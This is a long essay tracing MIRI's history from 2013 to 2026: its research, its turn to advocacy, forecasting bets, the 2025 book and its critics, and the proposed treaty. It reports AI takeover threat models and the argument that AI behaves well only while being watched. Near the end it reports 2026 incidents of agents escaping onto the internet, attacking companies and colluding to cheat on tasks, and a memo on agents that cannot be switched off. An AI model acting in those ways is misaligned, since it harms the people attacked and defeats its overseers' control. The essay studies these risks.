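Yudkowsky made the argument about agents in his 2013 paper. If a machine can work out how many paperclips would result from each possible action, connecting its answers to motors turns it into an agent that makes paperclips. Yudkowsky used this example to show that a very capable machine can have almost any goal, and the example shows this well. It also confirms Karnofsky's view that calculating a plan and carrying it out are separate steps.

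Yudkowsky explained why he would not insist on an exact definition of intelligence. Early scientists who asked why fire is hot could point at a burning heap of sticks. If they had begun by defining fire as the release of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, they would have built a mistake into the question. He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", the ability to reach goals in many fields without wasting resources, but he did not want the debate to depend on this definition. Leaving the definition open is reasonable for a term like "intelligence", which people can recognise from examples. It would not have helped Hibbard, who needed to know what counted as "good" before any Friendly AI existed to point at.

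### The Summit is sold and the name changes

In December 2012 the Institute sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a teaching organisation in Silicon Valley that Kurzweil had co-founded. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* presents the sale as part of a move towards a more focused research programme. The Summit made a small profit in 2011, so the Institute gave up some income as well as its main public event.

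The buyer and the seller also had confusingly similar names, so the Institute agreed to change its name as part of the sale. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The *Timeline*, which puts the change in 2012, gives another reason: the new name better reflected the Institute's work on AI, as opposed to futurism in general.

Both reasons are believable. The agreement explains the timing, and the narrower focus explains why the Institute was willing to give up a name it had used for twelve years. Yudkowsky had already spent years explaining that he and Kurzweil meant different things by "the Singularity". In his 2013 paper he used the word mainly for other people's theories and called his own subject the intelligence explosion.

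## 2013–2026: From building AI to opposing it

When the Institute became MIRI in January 2013, it was still looking for a way to build a superintelligence that would be good for humanity. It spent most of the next decade on mathematics, until its leaders decided that they would not finish the work in time. By 2024 it was asking governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

### Agent foundations

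MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* quotes MIRI's researchers conceding that it is difficult to specify "beneficial behavior" concretely, which had been Hibbard's complaint in 2003. They conclude that somebody has to find a way to build agents that reliably learn what to value. A reader commented that claims about AI now seemed more plausible, partly because MIRI had become better at communicating.

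Other parts of the agenda took up the old plan to prove that an AI would keep its goals while it rewrote itself. Suppose an AI acts only if it can prove, in some formal system, that the action is safe, and it is considering a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it would need to reason that the successor acts only on what it has proved, and that its actions will be safe because whatever it has proved is true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true. The AI can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation's system has to be weaker than the one before. Hibbard had suspected in 2005 that Gödel's theorem would cause trouble for the plan, though his argument was less sound than the suspicion itself.

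MIRI's best-known result, logical induction, came in 2016. People often call a mathematical statement "probably true" before anyone has proved it, but ordinary probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1 from the start. Scott Garrabrant and his co-authors treated each probability as the price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true. Any efficient computer program may trade the tickets, and their procedure sets prices so that no such program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. For example, in a long list of statements that each claim some distant digit of pi is a 7, about one in ten should be true. If the tickets kept selling for 30 cents, a program could make unlimited profits by selling them, so the price has to settle near 10 cents until there is time to compute the digits.

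This was real mathematics that other people could check. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records grants from the Open Philanthropy Project, which Karnofsky helped run, of $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million in 2020. MIRI also began to set targets, as Karnofsky had asked in 2012. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Garrabrant forecast how much progress MIRI would make that year in each of five research areas, a job he took over from Nate Soares, the executive director.

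### Research kept private

In November 2018, *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it explicitly decided to release them. In 2017 MIRI had begun a new line of research to find foundations for AI that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to the methods used to train neural networks. It would not publish the technical details any time soon.

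Soares called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 would have been. At twenty he was no longer puzzled, because later mathematicians had worked out concepts that he could learn. He thought that conversations about the Singularity in 1998 had gone in circles for lack of such concepts, and that even Yudkowsky had said things that now sounded confused. In his view, scientists had been right to notice this confusion, and they began to take the subject seriously only after its advocates had made their ideas coherent.

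The head of the organisation conceded this, and said it was still the case. He could explain only "vaguely" why training a system to pursue a goal might not produce a system that wants that goal. He wrote that naming a problem precisely is half the battle, and that nobody could yet do so for this one.

He gave several reasons for secrecy. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas took time. An insight into how to make AI safe might also help someone make it more powerful, much as probability theory helped people discover methods that can recognise a cat, even though it cannot do so by itself. Researchers who worried about this had been avoiding whole lines of thought, and said they thought more freely when their work was private. He compared MIRI's unfinished work with the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood electromagnetism by intuition long before James Clerk Maxwell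 put it into equations.

The comparison is a fair defence of vagueness as a stage in research, but Faraday's notebooks recorded experiments that others could repeat, so nobody had to take his intuitions on trust. Soares acknowledged that donors would find it harder to judge whether MIRI's work was worth supporting, and that MIRI would lose outside criticism. He also said he was trying to convey what he believed and not necessarily why, whereas Kruel had asked for the reasons in 2010.

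Soares added in a footnote that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to human extinction. MIRI had given up its founders' aim of building AGI, but it still wanted whoever built it to succeed, and now hoped to give them a clear view of the problem.

### From research to advocacy

At the end of 2020 MIRI told its supporters that the new research had progressed too slowly and that MIRI was moving away from it. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy, "death with dignity", ostensibly as an April Fool's joke. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Jakub Kraus, 2025) quotes the announcement's opening: "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". (Alignment was by then the usual name for what Yudkowsky had called the problem of Friendly AI.) In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long list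 of reasons to expect failure.

Meanwhile, companies were making rapid progress with the kind of system that MIRI thought hardest to make safe. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In early 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week, and a journalist asked about it at a White House briefing. In November 2023 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, submitted a written statement (2023) to a United States Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios".

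MIRI made the change official in its 2024 strategy update, where it said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The one objective of its communications plan was to "convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide", because MIRI believed that nothing less would save humanity.

A reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter asked whether it was time for the institute to change its name again. The reader wrote that "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" had been safe enough in 2013 but was an odd name for an organisation that wanted to ban research into machine intelligence.

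### Christiano asks for predictions

Before MIRI turned to the public, Yudkowsky spent part of 2021 arguing with researchers in his field who doubted his forecasts. The most persistent was Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model by rewarding answers that people prefer. MIRI published their written dialogues that November.

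Christiano and Yudkowsky were continuing the debate with Hanson. Christiano expected AI to transform the world gradually, though still very fast by ordinary standards. By "gradually" he meant that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so people would notice it well before the one-year doubling. Yudkowsky thought the economy might look fairly normal until shortly before an AI became able to destroy it.

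Christiano pressed Yudkowsky for an earlier event on which their predictions differed, since a forecast about the end of the world is of little use in choosing between forecasters. Yudkowsky found this difficult because he thought his view implied a good deal about the eventual outcome but little about the years before it. Hanson had run into the same problem in 2008, when he tried to test Yudkowsky's abstractions against history.

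They did find one question, which was whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad could win a gold medal, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. The Olympiad is a contest for school pupils, with six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky above 16%. An existing challenge required the program's builders to release it publicly beforehand, but Yudkowsky left this condition out because he was forecasting ability, not willingness to share. Christiano also put the chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth, in one of those years below 4%. In February 2022 he restated the terms so that nobody could reinterpret them later.

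### July 2025

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that experimental models had scored 35 out of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems within the time limits, the minimum for a gold medal. Each model solved five problems and failed on the sixth. The contest's own graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its own.

Yudkowsky's forecast of the gold medal was therefore better than Christiano's, although he had said only that it was more likely than Christiano thought, not that it was likely. If the limits they gave are treated as exact figures, the result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's. A person who had trusted them equally should now favor Yudkowsky by two to one, or 67%. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky this small amount of credit, one bit of information,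 and that they would need many more such bets.

The failure on the sixth problem fits Christiano's other forecast, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for that problem, so the result does not help compare the two forecasters.

The medal is also better evidence of fast progress than of sudden leaps, and a school contest cannot show whether one project will outpace all the others. In July 2024 a Google DeepMind system had missed gold by one point, though it needed up to three days for some problems, so observers had a year's warning. However, Christiano had written in 2022 that a gold medal would raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from about 30% to about 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended on bursts of engineering effort as well as on steady growth.

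Christiano had become much more alarmed by November 2026. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one-in-three chance that within a year, if nobody slowed down, there would be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. In his lectures that month (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if companies built AI as fast as they could. He spoke only for himself, but he sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which makes his warning harder to dismiss as an outsider's.

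Measurements contributed to the change of mood. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the research organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Estimates of this kind were missing in 2008 and 2021. This one shows strong feedback, but not that the process could sustain itself without people.

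Christiano and Yudkowsky agree much more about the urgency than they once did, but they still disagree about the odds. Christiano wants laboratories to pause until they can protect their models from theft, then proceed with better controls. The New York Times (2025) reports in *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* that Yudkowsky told a journalist that AI was 99.5% likely to kill the journalist.

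### The case in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. "It" means a superintelligence built with anything like present methods. As Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes it, the book has a part on why AI is dangerous, a part that tells one possible story of the disaster, and a part on what to do. The argument goes roughly as follows:

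1. Nobody designs a modern AI in detail. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the outputs look right, and they do not understand what the numbers have come to mean.
2. Training rewards behaviour, so it does not determine what the system will want. Natural selection "trained" humans to pass on their genes, and they invented birth control and ice cream.
3. A system capable enough to replace people at difficult, long-term work will pursue goals of some kind, and those goals will probably be strange.
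4. For almost any strange goal, a superintelligence would do better with the matter and energy that people depend on, and it would be able to take them.
5. Engineers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone. The methods then have to work the first time on a system that is strong enough.

The second and fifth steps give a reason, missing in 2010, to think that careful builders would probably fail. They concern the methods companies actually use, so Goertzel's objection that nobody planned to build a random mind does not apply to them.

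The second step is stronger evidence that an AI's goals will differ from its builders' intentions than it is of how much they will differ. People use birth control, but most still love their children, which is close to what natural selection favoured. Whether a superintelligence would let humanity survive depends on the size of the difference, which can't be inferred from evolution because AI is trained in a different way. Also, nobody inspected the minds that evolution was producing or changed the process to correct unwanted results.

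The title gives no probability, and the authors' figures measure different things. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that in October 2026 Soares, by then MIRI's president, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years above 50%. That estimate allows for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence in that time. For example, if a superintelligence is 95% likely to kill everyone and there is a 55% chance that somebody builds one within ten years, the chance of extinction in that period is about 52%. Someone could therefore fully accept the title's claim and still expect to survive the decade, if they thought nobody was likely to build a superintelligence by then.

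Zvi Mowshowitz, a sympathetic reviewer, added a qualifier to the book's title in *Book Review*, writing that if anyone builds it, everyone "(probably)" dies. He thought this was enough reason not to build it.

### Critics of the book

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run the AI start-up Mechanize, wrote one of the most hostile replies. They have an interest in the outcome because their company works on automating jobs. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, they complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to" and call the book the closest thing to one. They expected evidence but found the book full of parables, without clearly stated premises or a theory that data could refute. They argue that current AI systems mostly behave in recognisably human ways, and that its authors do not count this as evidence against their view.

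The book's online supplement answers that a system's good behaviour while it is weak and being watched tells people little about what it would do with power, just as a dishonest employee behaves well while the manager is watching. In an anniversary post, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) pointed to bad behaviour that had since occurred in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents got loose on the internet, attacked other companies, and coordinated with one another to cheat on their tasks.

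Bayes's theorem shows why the two replies can't both be used at full strength. Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares's theory gives a 60% chance of serious incidents like these by 2026, and the rival theory gives 20%. The incidents then triple the odds on their theory. Having no incidents would have halved those odds, since the theories give that outcome a 40% and an 80% chance respectively. If bad behaviour is strong evidence for the theory, good behaviour must be at least some evidence against it, a rule Yudkowsky himself taught in the Sequences. He and Soares can fairly count the incidents as evidence, but it is also fair for Mechanize to ask what they would have concluded from a summer without any.

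Erdil is less dismissive than the essay suggests. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected superintelligence the following year, put it above 50%. They agreed that a plan was needed at either probability, but disagreed about how much it matters that present systems seem fairly nice.

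Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk* and a more sympathetic reader, objected in her review that the book hardly defends MIRI's long-held claim that an AI would improve itself in a sudden rush. In her view, the book's conclusion still depends on this claim, because if abilities grow gradually, researchers can learn from each generation of systems before they build the next. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the argument doesn't require a sudden rush because, however slowly AI improves, there has to be a first system able to overpower humanity, and nobody can practise on it.

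Harms is right that the threshold exists at any speed, but speed determines how much the first dangerous system differs from the last safe one. Methods that worked on the safe system have a good chance of working on the dangerous one if only a few weeks of ordinary progress separate them. The two may have very little in common if the system rewrites itself overnight. The argument therefore doesn't require a hard takeoff, but the near-certainty of the title is much harder to justify without one.

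Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalled that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He thought readers should notice this but not give it too much weight, because a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". A commenter on MIRI's 2024 communications strategy raised a more awkward failure, which was that MIRI's older examples concerned machines that grant wishes in disastrous ways, while language models had turned out to be helpful genies "who basically just do what we want". The commenter thought this left only more obscure arguments about training. The fear that AI would misunderstand people is indeed much less plausible now, but Yudkowsky's 2003 example of the smiling mannequins did not depend on it.

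### The complaint about specificity continues

MIRI had now set out its argument in a popular book and a long statement on its website, and critics turned to the wording. MIRI's researchers said in *The Problem* (2024) that they would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. These phrases are as hard to turn into numbers as Vinge's "surprised" was in 1993.

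A longer dispute followed when MIRI posted the statement, *The Problem*, on LessWrong in August 2025. A reader challenged its claim that once an AI can do a task at all, it far surpasses people at it "very soon afterwards". The reader asked whether this meant within ten years, and said that Go seemed to be one of the few cases that fitted, and only if one ignored the years in which programs played it badly. A defender conceded that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic" but defended the more modest point that skilled humans are not close to the top of the possible range in most fields, for which Go and chess are good evidence.

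Sympathisers also had trouble understanding MIRI's position. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* recounts many discussions aimed at finding out why informed people still disagreed about how hard alignment is. It describes taking "a surprisingly long time" to see how much of MIRI's position rests on a low opinion of human competence. A person can believe that alignment is technically solvable but that hurried, competing companies will not solve it. Because this premise is about institutions rather than machines, evidence about how companies handle accidents is directly relevant to it.

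Donors in MIRI's 2025 fundraiser wanted to know what it would do with their money. MIRI replied that it could offer no useful comparisons for judging its future projects, because it meant to try things it had never tried before. The book was the best evidence that it could succeed at something new. The donors' question about plans was smaller than Kruel and Karnofsky's earlier request for the reasoning behind the research, and a campaign has some reason not to announce its moves. But the donors were again left to judge the people rather than the programme.

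### The proposed halt

MIRI published its draft treaty in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to stop dangerous progress until people can develop AI without these risks, while leaving current, safe applications available. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Its main provisions are these:

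- **Training.** Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and monitor runs above 10²².
- **Chips.** Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered facility that inspectors can monitor.
- **Research.** Members would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.
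- **Verification.** Inspectors would track chips from the factory onwards and check what their owners use them for, because the parties do not trust one another.

The proposed limits are low. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, twenty times the proposed maximum of 10²⁴. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen of them running at 40% efficiency would need about five years to reach that maximum. A small group could therefore keep its machines unregistered and still have little chance of secretly training a banned model.

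The agreement would ban research because the amount of computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. If it fell to a third each year, then after five years a training run at the legal limit would achieve what takes 243 times as much computing today, and the limit would no longer protect anybody. But research is the hardest thing on the list to police. Chips come from a few factories, and large data centres use enough electricity to be conspicuous, but an idea for a better algorithm can be written on a sheet of paper. Scher and colleagues accept that new methods could weaken the agreement and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

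MIRI explains in *Announcing* (2026) that it compared four ways governments might respond to AI and judged that all except a halt carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Soares would still allow narrow systems, such as programs for cancer research or safer cars.

### The four reasons against suppression

In 2000 Yudkowsky had given four reasons for not suppressing technology. The halt is the kind of measure they were meant to rule out.

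He had compared mutual suppression to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides lose by sabotaging each other's technology. MIRI now rejects this for superintelligence, because it believes that nobody gains from the technology, including its builder. Suppose a government thinks there is a chance *p* that a superintelligence will kill everyone, whoever builds it. If it is sure that a rival will build one anyway, holding back does not reduce *p* and costs it the chance to be first, so it will build. If it is sure that the rival has stopped, it should build only when

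(1 − *p*) × gain from success > *p* × loss from extinction.

If a government counts extinction as ten times as bad as success is good, it should hold back whenever *p*, the probability of extinction, is above about 9%. It can therefore want a treaty while being much less confident of extinction than Yudkowsky is. But even a very frightened government has reason to race until it can see that its rival has stopped.

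MIRI's system for tracking chips is meant to address the practical objection that rogue states would carry on regardless. This is a better answer than Yudkowsky could have given in 2000, when he expected that a few programmers with ordinary computers would be enough to build AI. The system depends on AI continuing to need large amounts of scarce hardware. It also depends on enforcement against countries that refuse to join, which is why Yudkowsky mentioned airstrikes.

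Yudkowsky's fear that one ban would lead to others, on AI and on brain enhancement, still applies. MIRI now wants the ban on AI, but Yudkowsky and Soares hope that more intelligent humans might solve alignment. An authority with the power to stop one dangerous line of research could also decide to stop work on enhancing human intelligence. The exemptions for narrow AI show that MIRI wants a limited ban, but not how it would be kept limited. Thiel's talk of a world government exaggerates a real weakness in the proposal.

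The ethical reason was that human beings cannot trust themselves to decide which technologies others may develop. MIRI rejects this in practice, and has a good argument for doing so. Companies that build a superintelligence are also deciding for everybody else, without asking permission. A treaty would at least give the decision to governments that answer to some of the people affected. The old principle's warning about self-trust still applies. In 2000 Yudkowsky doubted that he knew better than the people working on dangerous technologies, but his estimate of 99.5% leaves almost no room for that doubt.

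### Late 2026

MIRI gained a more receptive audience in the year after it published the treaty. In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that companies were racing towards a superintelligence that improves itself (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (listed in the references of The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*).

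MIRI was by then largely a publisher and lobbyist. It ran *AI StopWatch*, a daily news service that also covered jobs, robots and privacy, hoping that readers who came for these topics would listen to the argument about extinction. Its technical governance team had six papers at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. According to *MIRI Newsletter 124* (Stewart, 2025), Bourgon had testified before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. That autumn MIRI updated a memo collecting Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation on AI, and published another in which it argued that agents would soon be able to sustain themselves, so that nobody could simply switch them off.

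In a position paper endorsed by Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky, MIRI said that it had been warning of extinction for over two decades. Yudkowsky was indeed warning of an accidental catastrophe by 2003, but for roughly the first half of that period the Institute was also raising money to build a superintelligence.

### Who is still a singularitarian

MIRI's staff no longer call themselves singularitarians. The word had already begun to lose its original meaning in 2005. Yudkowsky had required singularitarians to work for the Singularity, but Kurzweil's definition that year required only that they understand it and have reflected on what it means for their own lives.

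David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, still has the word "Singularitarian" on his business card. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, he uses it for six beliefs: that AGI is possible, that it could arrive within a few decades, that it would fundamentally change human life, that it would be very hard to control, that some possible outcomes are terrible, and that others are wonderful. He supports the claim about timing with a 1902 interview in which the physicist Lord Kelvin said that no aeroplane would ever be a practical success. Alcock and Brown flew across the Atlantic seventeen years later. The example shows that experts can be far too pessimistic about a technology, but it doesn't show that they are too pessimistic about AGI.

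Wood also rejects the idea that a superintelligence would automatically have superior ethics. He observes that clever people are not reliably good, and that a machine's ethics might not match ours even if they were excellent by its own standards. Yudkowsky reached this position several years after writing the "Principles", and Wood includes it in his definition of the word.

By Wood's definition, then, a singularitarian need not want anyone to build AGI soon or work to bring it about. Soares could accept all six beliefs and still campaign for a halt. He would meet the first half of the 2000 definition, since he thought in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy, but not the second. Most of the people who now meet both halves work for AI companies. Many of them think a superintelligence would benefit everyone and are trying to build it, but hardly any use the word "singularitarian".
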